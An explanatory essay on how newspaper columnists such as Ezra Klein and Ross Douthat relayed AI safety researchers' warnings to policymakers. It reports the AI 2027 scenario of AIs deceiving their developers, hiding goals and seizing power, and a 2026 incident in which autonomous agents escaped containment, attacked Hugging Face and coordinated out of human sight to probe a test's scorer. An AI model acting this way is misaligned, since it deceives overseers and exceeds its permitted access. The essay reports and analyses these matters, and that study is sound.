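# Newspaper columnists as conduits between AI safety researchers and policymakers

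## Columnists, AI safety researchers and policymakers: the background

Since 2023 a few widely read American newspaper columnists have relayed the warnings of AI safety researchers, technology company insiders and former officials to an audience that includes politicians and their staff. On 4 March 2025, for example, Ezra Klein, an opinion columnist at The New York Times, released a podcast episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein said that people in industry and government kept telling him that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. He then interviewed one of them, Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI. Lee (2025) writes in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan was then trying to persuade journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen of this. Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Ezra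 Klein’s new take on AGI* that Klein had given little reason for his confidence beyond what these people told him.

Klein was acting as a conduit, someone who passes a claim from the people who hold it to people who can act on it, whether or not he endorses it himself. In 2023 he was already covering the safety researchers' worries, but said he was not yet convinced that the next language models would be a big advance. By March 2025 he had endorsed the claim that AGI was close, which was much of what bothered Marcus.

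### The people involved

AGI means an AI system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though speakers define it differently. Buchanan defined it as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do, which Marcus thought reasonable. Other researchers find the concept too vague to be useful. Two people who both tell a columnist that AGI is three years away may therefore be predicting different things. The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

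The AI safety community consists of researchers, nonprofits, funders and lab staff who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including, for many of them, human extinction. Some of them work for the companies whose products they worry about. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on large global problems, Klein distinguished this community from the field of AI ethics, whose members worry about systems that are biased or spread disinformation. People in that field often regard talk of extinction as hype that draws money to a handful of companies.

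The safety community overlaps with effective altruism, a loosely defined movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how a person's money and time can do the most good. Its main causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophes, including those AI might cause. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, effective altruism shares many members and ideas with rationalism, a movement that formed online among readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since the 2000s Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might kill everyone. Many in the Trump administration blame effective altruism for exaggerated fears about AI.

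These circles are small. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was once the roommate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who founded the company with him and others. When people share information, employers, funders or friends, their views are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected people. If ten acquaintances all expect AGI by 2028, for example, they may all be repeating the same estimate.

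Policymakers are elected politicians, appointed officials and the staff who advise them. Staff are included because they can be an important audience. Klein told 80,000 Hours that a think-tank report with seven readers can still matter if five of them are congressional staffers who have to work on the subject.

AI safety researchers want governments to act, but in 2023 many had few ways to reach officials. Klein said that his friends in the field, some of whom sincerely believed humanity might die out, did not know who he meant when he mentioned Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House's work on a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, or Ted Lieu, a congressman active on AI. A columnist with a large following gives these researchers a hearing they did not have to arrange themselves.

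Policymakers need someone to explain the technology. Klein worried that they were relying on the people who build it, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was about to convene a series of forums to educate himself and his colleagues. Former officials, like Buchanan, may also want a public platform for a view they formed in government.

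The columnists need guests and information. Three days after the Buchanan episode came out, Klein told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) that talking to people in the companies had helped him think through how the federal government should prepare for AI. Kevin Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times* that he had already written a book on AI and had a number of sources in the industry when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Altman and Amodei later gave two interviews each, and Hassabis three, to *Hard Fork*, the podcast Roose hosted with Casey Newton for The New York Times. This access is valuable to journalists, and the labs can withdraw it.

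### What a columnist may do

A columnist writes regular, signed opinion or analysis for a newspaper. Columnists now often host interview podcasts too, and for AI the podcasts have mattered at least as much as the columns. Four writers at The New York Times come up most often in this connection. Klein joined the paper in 2020 after co-founding the news site Vox. Ross Douthat, a conservative, wrote for the Times from 2009 and hosted the podcast *Interesting Times* until he left for CBS News, as Deseret News (2026) reported. Thomas Friedman was a Times reporter before the paper gave him a column. Unlike the other three, Roose was a technology columnist in the newsroom, outside the Opinion section, and calls himself a reporter.

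The Times keeps its newsroom and its Opinion section apart. Kathleen Kingsbury, who edits Opinion, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost Persuaded* (2026) that the two do not coordinate editorially. Within Opinion, the editorial board speaks for the newspaper as an institution, and its members vote on editorials, which usually run without a byline, according to *Journalists believe news and opinion are separate* (Lerner, 2020). A guest essay is a single opinion piece by an outsider, such as a researcher. The Times adopted that name in 2021 in place of "op-ed", according to Poynter (2021). Opinion publishes about two dozen guest essays a week, so a safety researcher who wants to address Washington in the Times does not strictly need a columnist. But columnists, unlike guest essayists, return to a subject for years and have followings that trust them on other matters.

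Columnists can make claims in their own voice that reporters would ordinarily attribute to someone else. In June 2026, for example, the Times columnist Lydia Polgreen wrote from Lebanon that the country's army was weak partly because American policy seeks to keep the region's armies weaker than Israel's. Columbia Journalism Review observes that in a news story the same assertion would probably have come from a named expert, and a State Department official would have answered it in the next paragraph. Similarly, Klein could say that he believed AGI was near, whereas a reporter with his material would ordinarily have attributed that claim to particular people and then found someone to dispute it.

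This freedom has limits. Kingsbury says that Opinion fact-checks its writers and asks them to seek a response from anyone they criticise, although the response is not always published. Not every reader can tell which set of conventions applies. In 2022 an Opinion video accused the Taliban of revenge killings, and Afghan officials threatened to shut the newsroom's Kabul bureau, although the bureau had not seen the video before its release. Those officials had much at stake and still disregarded the distinction between Opinion and the newsroom, so a busy congressional aide may disregard it too.

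### Five steps of influence

Saying that a columnist "influenced" a policymaker can mean several things, some much easier to show than others. Influence can be separated into five steps, each followed here by an invented example about the claim that AGI may arrive within three years.

1. Exposure. The policymaker comes across the claim. A Senate aide hears it on a podcast while driving to work.
2. Attention. The policymaker spends time on it. The aide asks a colleague for a two-page briefing.
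3. Belief. The policymaker comes to think it true. The aide now expects AGI before the senator's term ends.
4. Use. The policymaker employs it in argument. The senator repeats it at a hearing in support of a bill.
5. Decision. The policymaker decides differently because of it. The senator votes for a bill that she would otherwise have opposed.

Real cases do not always follow the steps in order, and many stop partway. People in the field told Schumer that AI companies might be unable to make their systems explain their outputs. By Klein's account, he kept explainability in his legislative framework anyway, so the warning reached him but did not change his decision. Use can also occur without a columnist. In 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies would have to issue warnings before Congress regulated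 those companies. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* places her remark among the reactions to a social media post by Meta's chief AI officer.

Klein's example of the fifth step is *Jump-Starting America*, an economics book that most people have never read but that was, as he understands it, fairly important to the CHIPS bill, which subsidised American chipmaking. His hedge is sensible because a decision has many causes, and the policymaker may have already held the view or picked it up elsewhere. Marcus made this point about AGI in March 2025, noting that Elon Musk, then close to President Trump, was saying it was imminent, as were Altman and Amodei. An official could have picked up the idea without reading the Times. Historians and political scientists handle this difficulty with process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by asking what records each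 rival explanation would have left. For instance, if a column changed a senator's mind, one might expect her office's emails to mention it and her position to shift only after it was published.

### Agenda-setting, the two-step flow and policy windows

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues get attention, not over what people decide about them. In the classic study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign what they considered the main issues. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of coverage each issue had received in the news they followed. This correlation alone cannot establish which way the influence ran, which is partly why later researchers turned to experiments. Applied to columnists, the idea concerns the first two steps, exposure and attention, and does not predict whether the fifth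 will follow. Klein doubts that attention leads smoothly to that step. He told 80,000 Hours that Congress often finds it harder to legislate on a question once it has become heated, and gave climate change and immigration as examples of big issues that remained deadlocked.

The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld set out the two-step flow of communication in *Personal Influence* (1955). Lazarsfeld had earlier studied voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 election, expecting to find that radio and newspapers changed their minds directly, but conversation seemed to matter more. Katz and Lazarsfeld proposed that ideas pass first from the media to "opinion leaders", people who follow a subject closely, and then from them to family, friends and colleagues. A columnist on AI doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because he is part of the media but also resembles an opinion leader, listening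 to specialists and relaying what he hears. Others may then relay his ideas further. In The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, from September 2026, a senior editor who usually attacks Klein quotes a passage from Klein's podcast about unreliable AI systems and tells his conservative readers that Klein is right. A Republican staffer who never listens to Klein could meet the argument there. Something similar happens within Congress, where Klein says most members take their lead on any given subject from about seven people.

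John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why governments suddenly take up ideas that have existed for years. Kingdon, a political scientist, interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections and the public mood. Occasionally the three come together and open a policy window, usually briefly. Policy entrepreneurs are people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and are ready to attach it to a problem when a window opens. A columnist could be a policy entrepreneur, or could just keep an entrepreneur's proposal in view until then. Based on his interviews, Kingdon rated the press well below interest groups and researchers as a source of the government's agenda.

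Klein's account of lawmaking is close to Kingdon's. He expected AI regulation to follow some accident, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous online scam, and he advised safety researchers to have ideas "on the shelf" by then, where others could find them. The ideas would need to come from a source policymakers already knew and trusted. An accident does not guarantee an opportunity to legislate. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped containment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The editor at The American Conservative thought the incident should have alerted people to the danger but had instead left the country less able to deal with it.

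### Timeline

- March 2023: OpenAI releases its GPT-4 model. In the same month Klein interviews the journalist Kelsey Piper and shows some sympathy for slowing AI development.
- Mid-2023: On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Klein urges safety researchers to build relationships with policymakers.
- 4 March 2025: Klein releases his interview with Buchanan.
- 15 April 2025: The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main rival view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.
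- July 2026: Douthat gives up his column and podcast to become a correspondent on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*.
- August 2026: Roose leaves the Times. Roose now contributes to The Atlantic and hosts an AI podcast with Newton in partnership with NPR.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and accuses AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that draws more than 100 million views. Days later Amodei publishes an essay arguing for a slowdown.
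- 9 October 2026: Klein interviews Narayanan in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

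## What the columns and interviews passed on, and from whom

### Klein and Buchanan, March 2025

Buchanan contacted Klein after the Biden administration left office. Klein was hearing from many former officials who wanted to talk about their achievements, but Buchanan wanted to warn people about what was coming. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Klein said that his sources had expected transformative AI in five to fifteen years but now expected it in two or three, during Trump's second term, and added, "I think they're right."

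Klein chose Buchanan partly because no AI company was paying him to promote the technology. Buchanan had also been at the centre of American AI policy, especially on China, and Klein wanted to discuss what a new administration full of people with strong views on AI would do. Buchanan's independence from the labs removes one reason to doubt him, but it does not show how he knew what he claimed. He said the trend lines he had seen in the White House looked very clear, but neither man explained what they measured.

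Buchanan's forecast was also weaker than Klein's introduction suggested. Klein spoke of systems that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and better than most people. Buchanan, who dislikes the term AGI, gave his definition and then said he was not sure the world would quite see such a system in the next four years or so. He expected "something like that", a system of remarkable breadth that would surpass people in some cases. When Klein asked whether it could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed but added "or key parts" of those jobs. A policymaker who heard only the introduction or read only the title would have come away with a firmer prediction than Buchanan made.

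Klein supplied most of the evidence himself. He had asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports, for a brief on the tension between the American constitutional system and today's polarised national parties. In minutes it produced one he thought at least as good as the median of what his research teams could produce in days. People at software firms had also told him that machines would be writing most code by the end of 2025 or 2026. That prediction has held up for at least one company, Anthropic, whose model Claude now writes most of its code, according to a summary of The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), in which Klein interviewed the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. AI labs, however, are unusually heavy users of their own products.

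The Ezra Klein Show published chapter times for its 66-minute Buchanan episode. The chapters cover the race with China for about 22 minutes, AI safety for 18, workers for 9, the federal government for 4 and the need for better AI policy for less than 3.

Klein observed that nearly everyone in American AI policy wanted to reach AGI before China did, and asked why. Buchanan answered with examples from intelligence work. Stronger AI would help a country break into its rivals' networks and defend its own. It could also search satellite images, of which the United States collects far more than its analysts can examine. He defended the export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 as a way to slow China down and give the United States a lead that it could use to work on safety. Klein objected that withholding the central technology of the next era was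 "pretty damn antagonistic" and might make China compete harder. Buchanan denied that the controls amounted to a declaration of war, and pointed out that he had flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials.

Klein also pressed Buchanan on business. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, opposed the controls. Buchanan replied that Nvidia's share price had risen tenfold since the controls began. Klein asked him to answer the stronger objection, that losing the Chinese market must reduce Nvidia's sales in the long run. Buchanan conceded this and said that national security was worth the cost. The audience therefore heard a specific policy on chips, its justification and some serious objections.

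The part on safety dealt mainly with how much the government should regulate. Klein played a clip of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, claiming that Biden officials had told him they would confine AI to two or three large companies. Buchanan rejected this account of the administration's aims. He said its AI Safety Institute tested models only with the companies' agreement, and the administration's one binding demand was that the top few labs share their safety test results. Some chief executives estimated that this took a day of employee work. Buchanan also disputed Vice President JD Vance's suggestion, in a speech in Paris, that caution gets in the way of opportunity. He argued that block signals and air brakes had made Americans willing to travel by rail. Klein offered nuclear power as a counterexample, since a few accidents, most of which killed few people, had led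 to rules that nuclear power's advocates believe strangled the industry.

Neither man mentioned human extinction. Klein came closest to the safety researchers' central fear when he compared building AI to "summoning an ally" that nobody understands and then handing it more and more decisions because China might do so first. Otherwise they mostly discussed cyberattacks, surveillance, biological weapons and accidents. Buchanan passed on a timetable that many safety researchers share, but little of their argument that advanced AI might pursue goals of its own.

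On jobs, Klein asked about 19-year-olds studying marketing. He suggested that new firms might need only one person to oversee seven AI systems, and that unemployment among marketing graduates could triple. Buchanan expected large but uneven effects, and pointed out that he was not a labour economist. He said the White House had consulted economists in 2023 and 2024, but any robust response would have needed Congress, so the work was "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". Klein answered that policies begin as intellectual exercises. He had advised safety researchers in 2023 to have ideas ready, and he now asked why the Biden White House had none for displaced workers. Buchanan shared Klein's doubts about retraining but had no alternative to propose.

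Klein and Buchanan agreed more readily that the federal government moves too slowly. Klein had heard people around the Trump administration argue that Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, DOGE, was making way for AI by stripping the government down. Both men doubted that this was its purpose. When Buchanan said that rules on government use of AI had kept his colleagues from asking Claude for a list of policy options, Klein called that "slightly damning". Klein, rather than Buchanan, raised the concern that AI might propose new drugs much faster than the clinical trial system can test them.

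Klein's main complaint, which he made near the end, was that people kept telling him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but when he asked what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". Buchanan replied that one can see a technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He left some decisions to the new administration, such as whether to make voluntary safety testing compulsory and whether to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He recalled the AI labs telling him that AI was coming sooner than he thought and that the government should get ready, but he recalled no specific lobbying from them. The closest they came to a request concerned electricity.

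Klein had already raised that concern in a column excerpted in *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment*, a German newsletter post. He quoted Clark's view that the future of AI will depend on who has enough electricity for data centres, and added a government laboratory's estimate that data centres would consume 6.7 to 12 percent of American electricity in 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who once worked for Klein, responded to the interview ten days later under the headline "Nobody knows what to do about AGI". Lee observed that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that means. His headline describes the exchange about jobs very well, but it is slightly unfair to Buchanan, who knew what he wanted on chips and would have liked to keep the AI Safety Institute.

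The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the same conversation in arguing that both the Biden and Trump administrations have been the "chief enabler" of American firms' race to AGI. It believes talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people.

### Douthat and Kokotajlo, May 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. He told Lawfare that the scenario is about 50 pages long and eventually goes month by month, and that at each point he and his co-authors wrote down what they thought was most likely to happen next.

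On 15 May 2025 he told the story to a much wider audience in Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. In early 2027 AI systems become good enough to do the job of a software engineer.
2. The leading American AI company uses them to speed up its own research. By the third quarter of 2027 they are doing all of it.
3. Some of the company's researchers find signs that the AIs are deceiving them. The company can apply an easy fix or a thorough one.
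4. If it chooses the easy fix, the AIs keep their unwanted goals and hide them better. They become superintelligent, and the government, afraid of falling behind China, gives them factories, a role in the military and freedom from regulation. Once they no longer need people, they kill them.
5. If it chooses the thorough fix, the AIs do what their owners want. Goods become abundant and hardly anyone has a job. One to three armies of AIs hold nearly all the power, so everything depends on who commands them.

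Kokotajlo also explained how an AI could acquire goals that nobody intended. Its goals develop through training, as a person's motives develop through experience, and aren't written in any line of code. He compared it to a call-centre worker who appears to want to solve your problem but may care more about whatever determines his pay. Developers can punish an AI for lying only when they catch it, so training may teach it to avoid getting caught. Douthat's audience heard a fair version of this argument, which is central to AI safety.

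Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo left out some important parts of the scenario. It covered the arms race but not China's theft of a powerful model from an American company, which Luisa Rodriguez noted was a big part of the scenario when she interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours. He told her that such a theft was quite plausible. The omission is a pity, because governments already work to protect companies from foreign spies. Douthat and Kokotajlo also didn't explain how the forecasters had arrived at 2027. The writer Jasmine Sun called the episode "less weedsy" than Kokotajlo's appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which she recommended to anyone who wanted the technical detail.

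Douthat tested the scenario in what he called his "limited, limited way" and was most sceptical about its speed. Having written about zoning, he knew that a factory needs land and supply chains however clever its designer is. He guessed that five to ten years would pass between the design of a good robot plumber and its mass production. Kokotajlo thought this reasonable but expected a much faster transition. He noted that the United States had converted car factories to make bombers within a couple of years during the Second World War, and said superintelligent planners with government backing might need only about six months. He added that even a five-year rollout would not help much if the AIs were deceiving everyone throughout.

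Douthat also asked whether AI's tendency to make things up might limit its progress. Kokotajlo replied that most such errors are honest mistakes, and he reserved the word "lie" for cases with evidence that the system knew better. Douthat questioned how much power intelligence confers, arguing that an AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency can't necessarily control a democracy. He also suspected that many people would still prefer a human plumber or research assistant. Kokotajlo agreed that each case needs separate consideration but did not change his forecast.

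These were good questions about the later stages of the story, but Douthat did not question the earlier step from AI that writes code to AI that does research much faster. The later dates depend on that step, so if it takes ten years, everything after it is delayed too.

Kokotajlo described the scenario as a best guess and said several times that the future is hard to predict. He told Douthat that he now thought 2028 more likely than 2027. The Times nevertheless headlined the transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". By September Kokotajlo was arguing that AGI could arrive by 2029, according to the notes to a podcast interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

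Douthat supplied much of the drama. He brought up Skynet and *The Matrix*, and he compared the end of humanity to a gardener exterminating rabbits that get in the way of the carrots. He sometimes went further than his guest, Kokotajlo, as Klein had with Buchanan. Douthat had the impression that people in the AI world think it "speciesist" to care too much about human survival, but Kokotajlo said only that some people do.

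The next day, in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025), Douthat gave newsletter readers three reasons to take the scenario seriously. The first was that bold predictions about AI, including one Kokotajlo made in 2021, had tended to do better than cautious ones. The second was that slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same problems. The third was that many of the rich and powerful people building AI hold beliefs like these, which Douthat thought worth knowing even if the beliefs are deluded. The third reason is not evidence for the forecast, but it shows how a columnist can pass on a claim while keeping some distance from it.

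Neither man proposed much for governments to do. Kokotajlo wanted Congress to be able to see what the most powerful AIs were doing, and wanted a democratic structure to decide the AIs' goals, much as civilians control the army. Douthat doubted that governments would regulate a danger nobody had yet experienced. The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which covers how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal rather than a prediction.

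### The earlier columns

Klein had begun relaying the safety researchers' warnings two years before Buchanan called. In *This Changes Everything*, Klein (2023) quoted Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center. Christiano expected that once AI was having a large impact, an "unrecognizably transformed world" would follow within years, possibly months. He was counting from that impact, so he was not giving a date, though a hurried reader could easily think he was. Klein also reported a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert saw a 10 percent chance that human failure to control advanced AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. Another question in the same survey asked about equally bad outcomes without mentioning control, and the median answer was 5 percent. Katja Grace, the safety researcher Klein quoted on the difficulty of slowing down, led the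 survey.

Klein added his own description of AI developers, with whom he had spent time since moving to the Bay Area in 2018. He asked them why they would build something they considered so dangerous, and many seemed to feel a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world. He compared them to people casting spells to summon demons, an image he credited to Douthat. He concluded that humanity must either adapt faster or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow the technology, but he did not say who would make that decision or how anyone would enforce it.

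Klein was more specific in April 2023, in *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them*. Many people in the industry had told him they badly wanted regulation, even if it slowed them down. He discussed some options, including requirements that companies be able to explain how their systems work, better security, independent audits and legal liability for harm. That month, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show answering listeners' questions drew on people who disagree sharply, from Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans, to the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of such fears. Later that year, in his conversation with 80,000 Hours, Klein supported direct government funding for safety research and for AI built for purposes other than profit.

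Roose published *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* on 14 March 2025. He expected one or more companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had built AGI. It is easier to predict correctly what companies will claim than what machines will do. To show that the alarm went beyond company executives, he named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and Buchanan, who had appeared on Klein's podcast ten days earlier. His recommendations were brief but practical, and included modernising the energy system, strengthening cyberdefences and speeding up the approval of drugs designed by AI.

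Roose also wrote about *AI 2027* on 3 April, the day it came out. His column included an outside critic, Ali Farhadi, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and told Roose that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. Douthat interviewed only Kokotajlo, so he had to raise the objections himself.

Friedman has relied chiefly on Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer. *Our New Promethean Moment*, from March 2023, describes Mundie showing him GPT-4 and telling him that it would change everything about how people do everything. In that column, Friedman called for coalitions of business, government, educators and others to manage the change. *The One Danger That Should Unite the U.S. and China*, from September 2025, proposed that the two countries agree to build a "trust adjudicator" into every AI system, a component that checks whether the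 system's actions are lawful and ethical. This is the most concrete proposal in any of these columns, but it is among the least tested because nobody knows how to build such a component that works reliably.

### Agents, jobs and a rival view in 2026

In his February 2026 interview with Clark, Klein discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* included a caution that had been missing in March 2025: it was not yet clear whether these tools made their users meaningfully more productive. The works cited included a paper by Clark and Jess Whittlestone on why and how governments should monitor AI development, where listeners could find a specific measure. *Hard Fork* carried the episode in its own feed a month later.

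In the Buchanan interview, Klein said that labour economists did not know what to do about AI. By May 2026 he was reporting that economists were quite sceptical that mass joblessness was coming, as the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) describes. He was passing on a reason to doubt what the labs were saying, including Amodei's warning that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. In a Quinnipiac poll that March, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier.

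Klein became more alarmed about control. In October 2025 he had interviewed Yudkowsky, and in *The Case Against Superintelligence* the computer scientist Cal Newport went through the interview clip by clip to rebut it. Newport thought most of the first part centred on the behaviour of today's AI, which is simple compared with the superintelligence Yudkowsky fears. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave Klein an actual incident to discuss.

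Helen Toner was the guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026), released on 18 August. She had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023 and now directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Klein was struck that the agents had set up message boards to coordinate with one another and had never asked a human whether this was all right. He mentioned hundreds of thousands of messages. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later counted over 70,000 messages and files on the board the agents used during the attack, though Klein may have been thinking of other activity as well. The episode's description states that the agents hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers to a test", but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published eight days after the episode,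 concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

In October 2026 Narayanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show to discuss the rival view that AI is a normal technology. Klein called Narayanan's essay with Kapoor "extremely influential". Nineteen months earlier, he had told listeners that the people predicting AGI in two to three years were right.

### What survived the retelling

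The table below lists what a policymaker could have taken from the main columns and interviews. The table's last column includes measures that the columnist or guest raised but did not fully endorse.

| Piece | Date or probability | Measures raised |
|---|---|---|
| Klein, March 2023 | 10 percent chance of losing control | Adapt faster or slow down |
| Friedman, March 2023 | None | Broad coalitions to manage change |
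| Klein, April 2023 | None | Explainability, security, audits, liability |
| Klein and Buchanan, March 2025 | Two to three years | Chip controls, voluntary testing, domestic energy |
| Roose, March 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | Energy, cyberdefence, faster drug approval |
| Douthat and Kokotajlo, May 2025 | 2027, revised to 2028 | Democratic control of powerful AIs |
| Friedman, September 2025 | None | A US–China "trust adjudicator" |
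| Klein and Clark, February 2026 | None | Government monitoring of AI development |

Specific measures appeared in print, though usually as a short list. Klein and Roose named more measures when writing alone than Buchanan or Kokotajlo did as guests. The columnists cannot have left out proposals that their sources never made, and Klein repeatedly asked Buchanan for proposals.

Later retellings give a better idea of what people retained. Two weeks after Douthat's interview, RealClearBooks' *What Will We Do With All That Free Time?* (2025) summarised Kokotajlo's report as an account of how AI could conquer humanity "by the year 2027". In the story he told Douthat, the company is still choosing between its two fixes in the third quarter of 2027, and he had already moved his own estimate to 2028. The summary repeated the date in the report's title without his correction. Interesting Times itself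 promoted the episode by mentioning "armies of robots" but not his doubts about timing.

The columns and interviews passed on the technical argument mostly as comparisons and anecdotes. The software developer Martin Fowler (2026), sharing the Toner interview with his readers in *Fragments*, chose the exchange about the message boards. The image is easy to remember and was accurate in essentials, but it does not explain why training produces such behaviour, which a regulator would need to know.

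A real event seems to have spread the warning further than any column did. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September 2026, Sun described how concern about rogue agents had merged with public anger at data centres. By then, safety researchers were reaching far more people than a newspaper column does, with Kokotajlo appearing on Joe Rogan's podcast and his fellow campaigner Nate Soares on Tucker Carlson's.

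The editor at The American Conservative who agreed with Klein passed on his point that physical infrastructure now depends on code, and called for a calm, bipartisan discussion. He wrote that he was not sure what exactly the country should do to reduce the danger.

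## What officials and columnists say about who was listening

### Vance and Douthat in Rome

Douthat's next guest after Kokotajlo was Vice President JD Vance, who offered him an interview in Rome while leading the American delegation to Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. Buchanan had approached Klein in a similar way, so both officials were looking for an audience. Vance and Douthat met on 19 May 2025, four days after Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo came out. The episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), appeared two days later. Most of the 66-minute conversation was about Catholicism, immigration and trade. They discussed AI for less than ten minutes near the end, and Douthat's printed excerpt of the same title omits that discussion.

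Douthat brought up AI by noting that the pope had said he was thinking about a Catholic response to it. Douthat asked Vance how likely AI was to transform the economy during Vance's time in office. He also mentioned that his last guest had been "making prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom", and asked how much Vance worried about less apocalyptic harms, such as people feeling obsolete.

Vance was relaxed about jobs. He said people in the 1970s had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, yet there are more tellers now than then. Douthat pointed out that this implied slower change than current predictions do, and Vance agreed. He was much more worried about everything else. He feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots designed to be addictive over other people, who have wants and needs of their own. He also thought cybersecurity might very soon cease to exist, so nobody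 could count on their bank account being safe.

Vance then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that reading the paper was enough to get the gist. Vance did not name Kokotajlo or *AI 2027*, but he was almost certainly referring to them.

Vance volunteered that he had not heard the episode. That half of his remark is easy to believe, because a guest trying to please his host would have said he had. He had also opened the interview by asking whether *Interesting Times* was really the podcast's name, which suggests he was not a regular listener, though he may have been teasing.

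Vance's claim to have read the paper is probably true, but it deserves a little more suspicion. Douthat had mentioned his last guest only in passing, so Vance could easily have ignored the paper. But Douthat had also just described him as the administration's point person on AI, and someone in that position would not want to seem less well read than the podcast's audience. Vance described nothing in the scenario, and Douthat told him he had the gist and did not ask which of its two endings he found more likely. "Reading" could also mean anything from reading all 50 pages to reading an aide's summary.

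### How the paper may have reached him

If both halves of the remark are true, Douthat was not the conduit, because the vice president read the scenario himself and missed the episode Douthat had devoted to the same story four days earlier.

In *AI 117 OpenAI buys device maker io* (2025), published within days of the interview, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz credited the document. Under the heading "Write That Essay", he told his readers that they would be surprised who might read one. His other example was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Ivanka Trump had read. Two famous readers are encouraging to essay writers, but they don't show how often essays on AI reach such people, because nobody tracks the ones that go unread in Washington.

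A columnist may still have indirectly led Vance to the paper. *AI 2027* had been out for more than six weeks when he mentioned it to Douthat, and Roose had written about it in the Times on the day it appeared. Vance did not say when he read it or who gave it to him. Aides preparing a politician for an interview usually look at the host's recent work, and Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, so Vance may have received the paper because of that episode without hearing it. But he had once been a venture capitalist, and many acquaintances in technology could have sent it to him. The scenario also features the vice president of the day, which could have drawn his office's attention. His remark to Douthat doesn't show how the paper reached him, though his emails or briefing papers might.

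The two men also knew each other privately. When Vance returned to Douthat's podcast in June 2026 for *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, he called Douthat "my good friend", though he was joking about blabbing to the media at the time. Vance's memoir *Communion* describes a conversation about Pope Francis in a hotel bar with an unnamed conservative Catholic writer, and Douthat revealed that he was the writer. The two could also discuss AI privately, and a columnist could influence a politician that way without publishing anything. Vance said that he does not disclose private conversations.

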